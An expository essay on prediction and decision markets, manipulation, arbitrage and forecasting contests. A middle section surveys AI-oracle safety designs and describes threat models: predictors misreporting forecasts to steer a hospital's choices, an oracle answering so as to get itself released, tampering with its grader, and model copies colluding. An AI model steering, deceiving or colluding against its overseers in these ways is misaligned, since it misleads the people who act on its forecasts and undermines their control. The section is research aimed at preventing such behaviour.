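Unreliable tests weaken the incentive to be accurate. An error of 0.3 in p becomes an error of 0.1 in the forecast of the test result, so the quadratic score penalises it a ninth as much. The company also has to know how reliable its tests are and report the results truthfully. Experts earn nothing for information that the tests cannot reflect, such as a rival's plan to launch the same product next year.

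A company without tests of its own can use one expert's private evidence instead. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving that expert a share of the profit so that he reveals his evidence, or comparing the reports of two experts. Neither method works if the experts collude.

### What a decision reveals

Conditional forecasts can mislead a principal even if nobody is trying to influence her. In a market on what a company's shares would be worth if it fired its chief executive, the price reflects what traders would expect the shares to be worth after learning of the firing. That expectation depends both on the firing's effects and on anything it would reveal about the company. Such a price is evidential, while a price that reflected only the effects would be causal. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, pointed out that conditional markets give evidential prices and can therefore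 lead to the wrong decision.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight gives the example of a board chair who may have a grudge against the chief executive. ("Futarchy" is Hanson's name for government by decision markets.) Suppose firing the executive would always raise the share price by 2 dollars. The chair has a grudge with probability 0.1, and would then certainly fire the executive and do other damage that lowers the price from 100 dollars to 60. Without a grudge, the chair fires the executive half the time.

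If traders learn that the executive has been fired, they put the probability of a grudge at 18 percent and the share price at 94.7 dollars. If he stays, they know there is no grudge and expect a price of 100. The markets therefore make firing him look like a mistake, although it would add 2 dollars to the share price in every case. If the chair decided by tossing a coin, the prices would be 98 if she fired him and 96 if she did not. Traders would learn nothing about a grudge from the coin toss, so the difference between these prices is the true effect of firing him.

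Letting the market make the decision takes the chair's motives out of it, but prices can still mislead. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with a 59 percent chance that it is always heads. People trade a contract on each coin that pays a dollar if it lands heads. The organiser flips the coin whose contract has the higher price and refunds the buyers of the other contract. Traders should pay more for B, even though it is less likely to land heads, because if somebody discovers that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back.

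In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson quotes Dynomight's account of what happened when Bolton Bailey ran this market. Everybody knew that A was more likely to land heads, but traders bid B's price far above A's. Bailey revealed the truth about B a day before the market closed, so the final prices did identify the better coin.

Hanson agrees that the earlier prices were misleading, which he blames on new information arriving after traders set prices but before somebody decides. He recommends announcing that a decision is about to be made and letting insiders trade, so that the price already reflects what the decision-maker knows. If the time of the decision is uncertain, the principal can open a new market just before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options.

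The timing matters because of another version of the coin market, in which the organiser might close the market at any moment. Suppose that each day the market is as likely to close without warning as it is to reveal the truth about B. A fair price U for B then satisfies

½(0.59 − U) + ½ · 0.59(1 − U) = 0,

which gives 74 cents. If the market closes early, the organiser flips B although A was slightly better. The error can be much larger. If B had only a 45 percent chance of always landing heads, its fair price would be 62 cents, still higher than A's.

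One reply to Dynomight's post argues that traders overpay only for options that the market is unlikely to choose, because otherwise they cannot count on a refund. Uncertainty about the refund does reduce the distortion, since traders who were certain to get one whenever coin B was a dud would pay up to a dollar for B. But at a price of 62 cents, the market still chooses the wrong coin.

Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can make traders bid their true beliefs if the organiser cancels every bet when the price is too low. Two traders who disagree only about what would have happened in the cancelled cases expect the same payout from any given bid. Chen and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that every action must have some chance of being taken.

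Their randomised market therefore solves this problem too. Suppose that after the truth about B comes out, the organiser flips B with probability 0.99 if it always lands heads and 0.01 if it always lands tails. She divides each trader's profit or loss by that probability. This weights the two possibilities by their initial probabilities, so B's fair price is 59 cents. The method requires her to follow the announced probabilities exactly. If she also acts on private information, the price again reflects what her decision reveals.

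In a simpler version, the principal announces that a coin toss will settle, say, one decision in twenty, and that she will cancel all bets on the other nineteen. She can use the market prices to make those nineteen decisions, and the prices will still estimate the causal effects of the actions. But traders may do little research if they get their money back 95 percent of the time, unless she raises the stakes.

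### Decision markets in use

Cryptocurrency projects are among the few organisations that use markets to make decisions. Butter's *futarchy today* (2024) distinguishes two designs. At MetaDAO, traders bet on the price of the project's token under each proposal. In conditional funding markets, projects compete for money according to their forecast effect on a chosen metric. Butter lists Uniswap and Optimism as examples of the second design. It gives confounding, the problem in the example of the board chair's grudge, as one reason not to use token prices. Unrelated news is less likely to affect a narrower metric, but a decision to fund a project can still reveal something about the project.

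The people who write the proposals may also be able to manipulate the prices. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that a proposer can make the token trade higher in the "pass" market than in the "fail" market without adding as much value as the prices suggest. The post suggests remedies, some of which require people to review proposals, and concludes that such a system cannot yet be both secure and fully automatic. This makes the markets less appealing to projects that adopted them so that nobody would have to be in charge.

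*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects more broadly that decision markets choose actions that are correlated with good results instead of actions that cause them. Randomisation answers this objection in theory, but a project using it would have to reject some proposals that the market favours and carry out some that it opposes.

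## Two designs for AI predictors that should not steer events

An expert whose pay depends on accuracy may give bad advice so that the principal takes an action with a predictable result. An AI model could do the same if its training led it to maximise its score. This is a problem for oracle AI, the proposal to build a powerful system that only answers questions, in the hope that it will be easier to control than one that can act for itself. Such a system can still influence events because people act on its answers.

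In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to intensive-care patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it.

| Forecast | Extra care | True risk | Expected quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | No | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 0.71 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.65 |

No forecast is accurate, because any forecast above 0.70 lowers the risk to 0.20 and any other forecast leaves it at 0.90. The forecast with the smallest loss is 0.70, and with that forecast these patients do not receive care that would save seven in ten of them.

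A predictor asked for separate forecasts with and without extra care can still lower its expected loss by misreporting. If it honestly reports a risk of 0.20 with care and 0.90 without, the hospital provides the care and the predictor's expected loss is 0.16. If it instead reports that care would raise the risk to 0.95, the hospital withholds care and the expected loss is 0.09.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, plan for a more extreme case. They assume that the oracle is far more intelligent than its users, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead them to release it, which would give it the highest possible reward.

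### An oracle that scores only when nobody reads the answer

Their counterfactual oracle separates the answers that people read from the answers that earn a reward. After the oracle has answered, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the operators switch it off with a reward of zero and then read the answer. Occasionally there is an "erasure", and nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and gives the oracle a proper score. The expected reward for an answer is therefore

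Pr(erasure) · (expected score of the answer, given erasure).

The oracle cannot change the first factor. The second factor covers only cases where nobody has read the answer, so the answer has no effect on the outcome and the oracle does best to report its honest expectation. The oracle gains nothing from an answer that would persuade people to release it, because its reward is fixed at zero whenever people read the answer. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that the idea also works for a model that only predicts the next item in a sequence and has no reward function.

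### Answers about a world that never read them

The oracle reports what would happen if nobody saw its report. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a small neural network that forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecasts, the profits are 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If a forecast is public, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes 70 percent of what it would have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that nobody saw, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published forecasts.

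For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast, the trained network forecasts 6. Once that forecast is public, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so an investor who wants to know what the company will earn gets the wrong number. The only accurate public forecast is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

A counterfactual oracle would, however, give the hospital the number it needs, a risk of 0.90. The hospital would then provide extra care, and the risk would fall to 0.20. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prove false because somebody acted on them.

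Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that once people have read an answer, the assumption that nobody reads it is false. Heitzig prefers answers that remain correct after publication, but does not want the oracle to choose among several such answers (fixed points), because that choice would give it power over events. Heitzig therefore proposes an oracle that reports a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule.

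In the bank-run example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate once published. Suppose the chance of a run would be 0.3 without any forecast. Under a mild assumption about how people react, repeated forecasting starting from 0.3 would reach the fixed point at 0.1, so Heitzig's oracle reports the range from 0.1 to 0.3. The depositors get a less precise answer, and Heitzig acknowledges that proper scoring rules have difficulty eliciting sets.

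### Few scored answers and other routes of influence

If the operators erase 1 percent of answers, they have to ask 100,000 questions to score 1,000, and do without those 1,000 answers. They must also be able to score every question automatically. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if they will test the treatment even when they never see the answer.

Users cannot get around an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expects them to do so, its best answer describes a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, whereas users want to know what would happen if both answers were hidden.

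The same problem arises if separate organisations run their own oracles. Suppose two investment firms use similar oracles, and one firm erases a forecast that the other publishes. The first oracle then learns from a profit that the second oracle's forecast has influenced. If both keep learning in this way, their forecasts for the company in the example will drift from 6 to 10.5, a self-fulfilling forecast of the kind that erasure is meant to prevent.

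A commenter raised this concern in reply to the post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The post describes the design as ordinary supervised learning in which developers choose the training examples at random after the model has answered. The model cannot predict which answers they will choose, so it cannot behave well only on those answers.

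The post also lists remaining dangers, including that an oracle might expect a hostile group to gain control of its training signal and give answers that suit that group. Another commenter, Alex Turner, pointed out that the grader is a physical machine, which a clever enough model might tamper with. The risk seems smaller if the machine only stores the answer and compares it with an independently recorded outcome. But a model that aims for accuracy and one that aims for a good recorded score behave identically until tampering becomes possible, so developers could not tell from training scores which one they have.

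A comment on *oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the design, describes an incentive that does not depend on cause and effect. An oracle might give an answer that would help free every oracle because it expects that others like it will do the same and that one of their answers will be read. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the extent that the design makes a model ignore the consequences of its answers.

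### Imagined erasures and disinterested training

Some later proposals don't use real erasures. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that somebody deletes the answer immediately. Users can then see every answer, but because no answer is really deleted, nobody can score the answers in the situation they describe. If the assumption contradicts the model's training data, any probability could appear valid. The paper therefore proposes that a second copy of the model judge whether revealing the answer could cause harm.

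Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, concentrate on how the predictor is trained. It learns from a fixed body of data, and developers never use the consequences of its published answers to adjust it or to choose between versions. They call it disinterested because nothing in its training gives it a stake in what its forecasts bring about. They prove that if dangerous predictors are rare and nothing in training favours them, training is unlikely to produce one.

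The proof does not cover misuse or honest mistakes. The design also needs a system that separates facts from records of what people have claimed. Bengio and colleagues specify what this system must do but do not provide an algorithm for it.

### Scoring predictors against one another

Hudson's joint scoring lets people read every forecast and act on it. The principal asks n predictors, at least two, what would follow from each possible action. She takes the action that looks best, and when the outcome o is known, predictor i receives

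Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, o) − [Σ s(pⱼ, o)] / (n − 1).

Here pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for the action she took, s is a symmetric, strictly proper score, and the sum runs over the other predictors. With two predictors, each receives its own score minus the other's.

As in a market scoring rule, subtracting scores that a predictor cannot control does not change its best forecast for a given action. But the predictor no longer gains when the principal chooses a predictable action, because that choice raises every predictor's score equally. It also doesn't gain by making events less predictable.

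The principal also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. In the main theorem, she believes the most favourable forecast for each action, and all the predictors know the true probabilities. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium she takes the action she would choose if she knew the probabilities herself, and every predictor is honest about that action.

The proof is easiest to follow with two predictors. Either one can guarantee itself a payment of zero by copying the other's report, and the two payments always add up to zero, so in equilibrium both must expect zero. The rest of the proof shows that any lie that changes the decision would let one of them earn more than zero.

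Suppose both predictors tell the hospital that extra care would raise the risk of death to 0.95. Either one can switch to the true figure of 0.20. The hospital then believes the more favourable forecast and provides the care. The predictor that switched has an expected quadratic score of (0.95 − 0.20)² = 0.56.

Now suppose both predictors claim that the risk without extra care is only 0.10, so the hospital withholds care. Either one can switch to the true 0.90 without changing the decision, because the hospital still believes the other's more favourable figure. The predictor that switches earns (0.90 − 0.10)² = 0.64. If only one had lied, the other would already be earning this amount.

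A real principal may not want to ignore the less favourable forecast. With two predictors, she can average the forecasts instead, provided she maximises expected utility or has similarly consistent preferences. With three or more, they might all understate how good the best action is, so badly that no single predictor could correct the average by changing its own forecast. She can avoid this by choosing at random which predictor to believe.

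### Why the penalty must be the others' actual scores

Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric score works for every principal, apart from adding a term that depends only on the other predictors' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise in AI systems by accident.

The hospital example shows why a similar-looking rule fails. The penalty has to cancel the advantage of predictable outcomes. The hospital might try subtracting the score the other predictor would expect if its own forecast were true. Two honest predictors would then expect a score of zero from every action, as they should.

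But if both predictors reported a risk of 0.95 with extra care, neither would gain by correcting its false forecast. A predictor that switched to 0.20 would expect a score of −0.16, minus a penalty of −0.0475, for a total of about −0.11. Subtracting the other predictor's actual score instead rewards the correction, because the false forecast scores badly once the hospital tests it.

The same rule can produce an accurate public forecast even when people react to the forecast. Suppose one predictor publishes a forecast p, and a second predictor sees it and submits a sealed forecast. The second does best to report f(p), the true probability once p is published. Under the quadratic score, the first then loses (p − f(p))² on average, so it does best to publish a fixed point, where p = f(p). In the bank-run example, the first predictor still has no reason to prefer the fixed point that keeps the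 bank open.

### Forecasts for actions the principal rejects

The principal never scores forecasts for the actions she rejects, so a predictor has no reason to lie about them but no direct reason to be honest. Another predictor could profit from a very inaccurate forecast by getting her to take the action, which limits how much a predictor can lie.

Suppose the hospital is also considering a second treatment, with a true risk of 0.25. If one predictor reported 0.35 for it, the other could report 0.19, making the treatment look better than extra care. The hospital would then choose the treatment, and the predictor that reported 0.19 would gain 0.10² − 0.06² = 0.0064. In equilibrium, neither predictor can report more than 0.30 for this treatment.

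The true risk if care is withheld is 0.90, but any report from 0.20 to 1 is possible. To get the hospital to withhold care, a predictor would have to report a risk below 0.20, which is a larger error than the one it would be punishing. Forecasts for close alternatives are therefore fairly reliable, but forecasts for bad options may not be.

The principal could make honesty strictly optimal for every action by always taking an action on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. But then even a tiny random error in a forecast could lead her to take a terrible action.

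Joint scoring also makes random choice safer. Chen and colleagues required every action to have some chance of being taken, however bad. With joint scoring, the principal can randomise only among actions she would be willing to take if she knew the truth. Under mild conditions on how she randomises, the predictors are honest about each of those actions, and she gives every action the same probability as she would with full knowledge. For example, a government would never have to promise a small chance of war. It would learn that war was unacceptable, but it might not get an honest forecast of the consequences.

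The actions must also be specific. If "extra care" could mean several treatments, a predictor might influence which one the doctors use. Listing every variant makes the list long, but Hudson shows that the principal can repeatedly halve it and ask which half leads to the better result. This takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions. One comparison is enough if a predictor first names the action she will end up choosing and she then compares it with all the others together.

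### Toy experiments

Hudson tested joint scoring in a simulated decision problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated principal chose actions at random, with higher probability for those with higher forecast utility. Hudson designed the training procedure to reward steering, so it accounted for how a change in the forecasts would change the principal's choice.

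One experiment compared ordinary training with two versions of joint scoring. In the "exact" version, the model competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, Hudson used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model.

| Training | Accuracy on chosen actions | Accuracy on all actions | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
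| Ordinary | Highest | Rose, then fell sharply | Levelled off early |
| Joint scoring, both versions | Rose | Rose | Kept rising |

The differences between ordinary training and joint scoring were statistically significant. Ordinary training gave the most accurate forecasts for the actions the principal took, because the model steered her towards predictable ones. A developer who checked only those forecasts would have picked the worst model.

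In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer and tried to train them not to. The exact version of joint scoring worked about as well as removing the reward for steering. This is expected, because identical copies always score equally and so gain nothing by changing the principal's choice. The dropout version reduced steering faster and further, and left the principal with higher utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the reward, but not over the exact version.

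The results changed little when Hudson used the quadratic score, averaged the forecasts or added more predictors. These results show that the method works when the training directly rewards steering and the principal is a simple formula. Hudson has not tested the method on real-world data.

### Predictors that know different things

The main theorem requires all the predictors to know the true probabilities. Hudson's later post, *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, considers a predictor that knows nothing and gives every outcome the same probability. Subtracting its score from a better-informed predictor's score is like subtracting a constant, so the better-informed predictor again gains from predictable actions.

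Suppose the hospital averages forecasts from two predictors, one of which always reports 0.5. If the other, informed predictor is honest, the average is 0.35 with extra care and 0.70 without it. The hospital therefore provides the care, and the informed predictor expects to earn 0.09. If the informed predictor instead claims a risk of 0.95 with care, the average with care rises to 0.725, so the hospital withholds care and the informed predictor expects to earn 0.16.

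Differences in knowledge also change what an honest predictor should report. The principal's choice of an action reveals something about the other predictors' forecasts, so each predictor does best to forecast the result given that she has chosen that action. Hudson looked for a scoring rule that would solve this problem and now doubts that one exists. Predictors might agree eventually if they forecast repeatedly and saw one another's reports, but they might also bluff early on, as traders do.

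In a project report, Hudson writes that private information made no difference in the toy model. This is only mildly reassuring, because dropout creates small random differences between forecasts, whereas the danger comes from a predictor that knows it has a lasting advantage on certain actions.

### Copies of one model, and collusion

Two copies of one model have the same knowledge, and with dropout the developer doesn't have to train a second model. But the design works only if each copy treats the other's report as fixed. If a copy expects the other to match its own report, it will expect a score of zero from every forecast, true or false, and has no reason to be honest. Hudson's post suggests that a model would avoid this if it followed causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by what it causes, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model follows it.

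Two predictors cannot both earn points from a joint lie, but they don't lose points either. If both report a risk of 0.95 with extra care, both still score zero. Predictors that share a goal outside the score can therefore pursue it without losing points, as long as neither earns points by breaking the agreement.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a similar danger in another of their designs, an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers. Suppose the operators consider any message of up to five bits safe, and ask two oracles for five bits each. The combined message has 1,024 possible values, and each oracle could supply half of a dangerous one. The operators can prevent this by checking and rewarding the first answer before asking for the second, but only if they can check each half separately.

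Joint scoring also assumes that predictors can only make forecasts. A commenter on Hudson's post imagines an election that everyone expects Bob to win. One predictor bribes Bob to withdraw and forecasts that Alice will win. It outscores the others by making their forecasts wrong, and Hudson agrees that the scoring rule does not prevent this.

### Whether a simpler pair would do as well

A critic of joint scoring proposed a simpler way to use two predictors. One, the adviser, recommends an action and receives a share of the resulting benefit. The other, the forecaster, then predicts the results of that action and is scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule. The adviser gains nothing from making the outcome more predictable, and the forecaster cannot change the recommendation, so both do best by being honest, even if they know different things.

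Hudson objected that the principal would have to specify what she values. The critic replied that she only has to rate the one result that occurs. With joint scoring, she has to compare complete forecasts covering many possible results. People may do this badly, and predictors may learn to exploit that. Hudson considers it safer for a person to see an action's possible results before choosing it, but the critic's forecaster could also provide those.

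Joint scoring has a clear advantage for a principal whose preferences depend on more than the average result. A hospital might reject any treatment with more than a 1 percent chance of killing a patient within a day, however good its other effects. It can apply that rule directly to the forecasts, but it cannot build the rule into an adviser's share of the benefit, because one patient's survival does not show how large the risk was.

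## Trading across linked questions

A trader who is active in two markets on related events may profit by deliberately losing money in one of them.

Suppose two LMSR markets forecast the same event, one with liquidity parameter b = 1 and the other with b = 100. Both prices are at 0.5, which is the true probability. A manipulator pushes the small market to 0.8 and expects to lose 0.22. If traders in the large market treat this as new information and move its price to 0.8, she moves it back to 0.5 and expects to earn 22.3, all of it at their expense.

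Alice's bluff was expensive because she had to lie in the same market where she hoped to profit. Here the lie costs a hundredth of what it can earn. The lie does not affect the event itself, whereas the traders Dai and colleagues studied moved Bitcoin's price to change what a contract paid.

### Why traders should not follow, and when they might

A careful trader in the large market would suspect that a jump appearing only in the small market was a mistake or a trick. Someone who believed the probability was 0.8 could expect to earn 19.3 by trading in the large market but only 0.19 in the small one.

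The followers can make the push unprofitable without ignoring the jump completely. The manipulator profits only if the large market moves by more than 3.3 percentage points. If the followers think that nine in ten such jumps are manipulation and the rest are real news, they will move their forecast to 0.53, and the manipulator will lose money on average.

Arbitrage, or profiting without risk from inconsistent prices, also works against her. An arbitrageur who knows nothing about the event can sell "yes" shares in the small market and buy the same number in the large one. His guaranteed profit is largest, at 0.22, if he trades until both prices reach 0.503. Almost all of the price change happens in the small market, because the large one is much harder to move.

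These defences fail if traders have reason to think the small market is better informed. For example, the large market might bar insiders or limit how much they can bet, so that real news appears in the small one first. Some traders may also use software that copies prices from another site without checking how little money is behind them. Arbitrage is only free of risk when one outcome logically settles the other. A false price for a state election can influence the national market, but nobody can make a certain profit from the difference.

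### A stake outside the market

The manipulator doesn't need a second market if she can gain from what people believe in some other way. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* gives the example of the CDC, the US public health agency, using a market forecast of flu activity to decide how much vaccine to buy. A vaccine maker could make money in the market by trading honestly, or sell more vaccine by pushing the forecast up.

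Suppose the market is an LMSR, the CDC believes whatever the price says, and the company gains s dollars if the CDC's belief rises from 0 to 1, with smaller rises worth a proportional amount. If the company believes the probability of a bad flu season is p, its best price r satisfies

r − p = (s/b) · r(1 − r).

Any stake therefore leads to some exaggeration. When s equals b, the best price is the square root of p, so a company with p = 0.2 sets the price at 0.447. If b is ten times s, it sets the price at 0.217. A larger b reduces the distortion but can cost the patron more.

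A buyer who knows about the stake can do better by taking it into account when interpreting the price. Let b be 1 and s be 2, and suppose the CDC knows that the company believes either 0.2 or 0.8. If the CDC trusted a price of 0.8, a company that believed 0.2 would gain 1.2 by deceiving it and lose only 0.83 in the market. If the company had to move the price to 0.88 to deceive the CDC, it would lose 1.22, which is more than it would gain. The CDC can therefore treat any price below 0.88 as a sign that the company believes 0.2. A company that believes 0.8 will move the price to 0.88 to prove it, losing about 0.03, and the CDC will learn the company's belief even though the price is higher than that belief.

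The CDC has to know the size of the stake to set this threshold. If it doesn't know whether the last trader was a vaccine maker or an epidemiologist with nothing to sell, it can't tell whether a price of 0.8 is an exaggeration or an honest report.

### How long a false price lasts

Other traders can profit by correcting a false price, and many economists have assumed that they do so quickly. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) tested this assumption on 817 markets on the site Manifold, where users traded in a currency that they could give to charity but not cash in. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers raised the price by 5 percentage points in a randomly chosen third of the markets, lowered it by 5 points in another third and left the rest alone.

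| Time since the push | Gap between markets pushed up and down |
|---|---|
| At once | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

More than half of the effect remained after two months. Within a week, traders undid 33 percent of the push in markets with more traders than the median, and 17 percent in the others. In markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, they undid 47 percent, compared with 23 percent elsewhere, though this difference is only weakly significant. A second estimate of the same probability seems to help traders recognise a false price, which suggests that links between questions can help correct errors as well as spread them.

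In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a push to the price lasts because traders treat the price as evidence. If a push moves the price from 50 to 55 percent and traders raise their own estimates in response, they have less reason to trade it back to 50. In the extreme case, they adopt the market price as their own estimate and nobody ever corrects it.

The markets were also very small. The researchers left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units of the site's currency (two dollars) to move by 5 points. In a market near 50 percent, someone who knew that the push carried no information could expect to earn at most about ten cents by reversing it, so it isn't surprising that few people did.

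A follow-up experiment pushed prices by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets that paid in a currency convertible to dollars. Traders appeared to correct these pushes somewhat faster, but the gap was still visible after six days. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a push of the same size would last longer in a very large market, because it would be more expensive to undo and would look more like real information. They have not tested this, and the larger profit from correcting the price would encourage traders to undo the push sooner.

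A computer simulation by Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, makes markets look more robust. One hundred well-informed traders bet on an election alongside a "whale", a single trader with a large budget who always overvalues one side by 10 points. The whale needed about 40 percent of all the money in the market to cause a noticeable error. In the simplified mathematics behind the simulation, the lasting error is

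(whale's share of the money) × (whale's error about the value),

so a whale with 40 percent of the money moves the price by 4 points. The formula has no threshold. A whale with 10 percent of the money still moves the price by one point, which is hard to see among the market's ordinary fluctuations.

The simulated traders receive new, independent evidence about the true probability at every step, which most people on Manifold did not have. Smart and colleagues also let traders copy the market price. Moderate copying made little difference, but when traders relied on the price alone, errors lasted longer and the price began to swing back and forth. Both studies therefore indicate that a market corrects itself only if its traders have some information besides the price.

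### Pricing linked questions together

An operator that runs both markets can merge them into a combinatorial market, which derives the prices of many related questions from one joint forecast. A trade on one question then immediately changes the prices of the others, so no gap remains for an arbitrageur. A trader who moves one price and then reverses the move through a linked question gets back exactly what she paid, unless someone else has traded in the meantime. She can still profit by misleading other traders, as in any single market.

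Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, use the example of the 2010 US college basketball tournament, in which 64 teams played six knockout rounds. Duke and Cornell could meet only in the fifth round, so at most one could win five games. Suppose separate markets put the probability of winning at least five games at 0.6 for Duke and 0.5 for Cornell. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.10 and will never owe more than $1.

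Each possible result of the whole tournament determines which shares pay one dollar and which pay nothing. To rule out trades that guarantee a profit, each share's price in dollars must equal the probability that it pays, with every price calculated from the same set of probabilities for the tournament's results. Any such set rules out these trades, and prices that no set could produce always allow a certain profit.

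Exact prices are hard to calculate because there are so many possible results. A tournament of 63 games has 2⁶³, or about nine billion billion, and the exact LMSR price of "Duke wins more games than Cornell" is a sum over every result in which that happens. Computer scientists have proved that calculating such prices is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle for which even finding one may take too long.

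Kroer and colleagues avoid the sum with a market maker that first prices each group of shares separately, then acts as its own arbitrageur by looking for the nearest consistent prices. It measures distance by the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee by moving the market there. The search starts from a short list of possible results and finds the mixture of them that comes closest to the current prices. An integer-programming solver, which is software for problems with yes-or-no choices, then finds the result whose addition would improve the mixture most. The search adds that result to the list and repeats until the remaining error is small enough. The market maker keeps the arbitrage profit, so the corrections never increase the patron's largest possible loss.

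Kroer and colleagues tested the method by replaying 63,689 bets from a market that Yahoo! ran on the tournament, with a limit of 30 minutes for each search. No search finished within the limit until 45 games had been played. From then on, the method's forecasts of games and teams had a median improvement of 38 percent in the logarithmic score over those of a faster method that removes only some of the arbitrage. But the 18 remaining games had only 262,144 possible results, few enough for a computer to list. The test therefore shows that consistent prices are more accurate, but the full method did not yet work at the start of the tournament, when there were too many possible results to list. They expect that better hardware and a longer time limit would let the method handle larger problems.

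### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Polymarket leaves it to traders to keep prices consistent. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) found that traders earned about $39.6 million from doing this in markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025.

| Inconsistent prices | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on the same question | $10.6 million |
| Several possible answers in the same market | $29.0 million |
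| Separate but linked markets | $0.1 million |

A trader could earn the second kind of profit if, for example, "yes" shares on all the candidates in an election cost less than a dollar in total. One account made $2.0 million from arbitrage in about 4,000 transactions. Some of this profit may have carried risk, because Saguillo and colleagues counted purchases made within about an hour of each other as a single arbitrage, and the price could have moved against the trader between purchases.

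The figure for linked markets is small partly because the search was narrow. A language model compared 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US elections and marked 1,576 as dependent. An automatic check and then a manual one left 13 pairs in which some answers in one market were logically equivalent to answers in the other. In one pair, for instance, traders bet on who would win the popular vote in one market and on whether the winner of the popular vote would become president in the other.

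The definition left out weaker links, such as the one between winning a swing state and winning the presidency. Prices for such pairs can be badly mismatched without offering anyone a guaranteed profit. A manipulator trying to influence one market through another would do better to choose a pair like this, because no arbitrageur could reverse the price change without taking on risk.

### Contests with one prize

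A forecasting contest can link unrelated questions. Most contests give the prize to whoever has the highest total score, so a contestant's chance of winning depends on all her forecasts together.

Suppose eleven people forecast ten events that everyone knows have a probability of 0.5, and the highest total score wins a prize. If they all report 0.5, each has a 1 in 11 chance of winning. If one reports 0.51 on every question, her expected quadratic score falls by only 0.001 in total, but she wins whenever at least six of the events happen. Her chance of winning is then 38 percent if the events are independent, and 50 percent if they all depend on the same election, so that either all ten happen or none do.

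On these linked questions, she has to shift her reports in the same direction every time. If she reported 0.51 on five and 0.49 on the other five, her gains and losses would nearly cancel, and she would always finish just behind the others. A contest encourages people to bet on one scenario across many questions, so the principal may get several confident forecasts that are all wrong together.

Contestants also have reason to exaggerate when they disagree. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8 and her only rival reports 0.9. If she reports 0.8, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. By reporting anything above 0.9, she raises her chance of winning to 0.8.

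Andrew Landgraf used this kind of reasoning to win a 2017 basketball contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He built one model of the games and another of his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

### Lotteries that make honesty optimal

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best unless it chooses the winner partly at random. Without randomness, once the other entries are fixed, a contestant's forecast only determines which outcomes make her win. Because there are infinitely many possible forecasts and only finitely many sets of winning outcomes, some different forecasts must give her the same chance of winning.

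Their solution, called ELF, is a lottery. With n contestants, contestant i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) · (Rᵢ − average score of the others),

where Rᵢ is her own score under a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1. The probabilities always add up to 1. As in joint scoring, subtracting the others' scores doesn't change her best report, so honesty gives her the best chance of winning. In the example above, she expects to win 50.5 percent of the time if she honestly reports 0.8. With several questions, the contest uses each person's average chance across them, and honesty remains best however the questions are related.

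The drawback is that accuracy raises a forecaster's chance of winning very little. In a contest with n people, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so with 100 people even a perfect forecaster loses at least 98 percent of the time. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no honest contest can rank people by the logarithmic score, because losses under that score have no limit.

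A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the probability that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1 as the number of questions grows. This can take many questions. If two forecasters' average scores differ by 0.02, the better one wins each lottery with probability 0.51, so she wins the contest about 74 percent of the time with 1,000 questions and 98 percent with 10,000.

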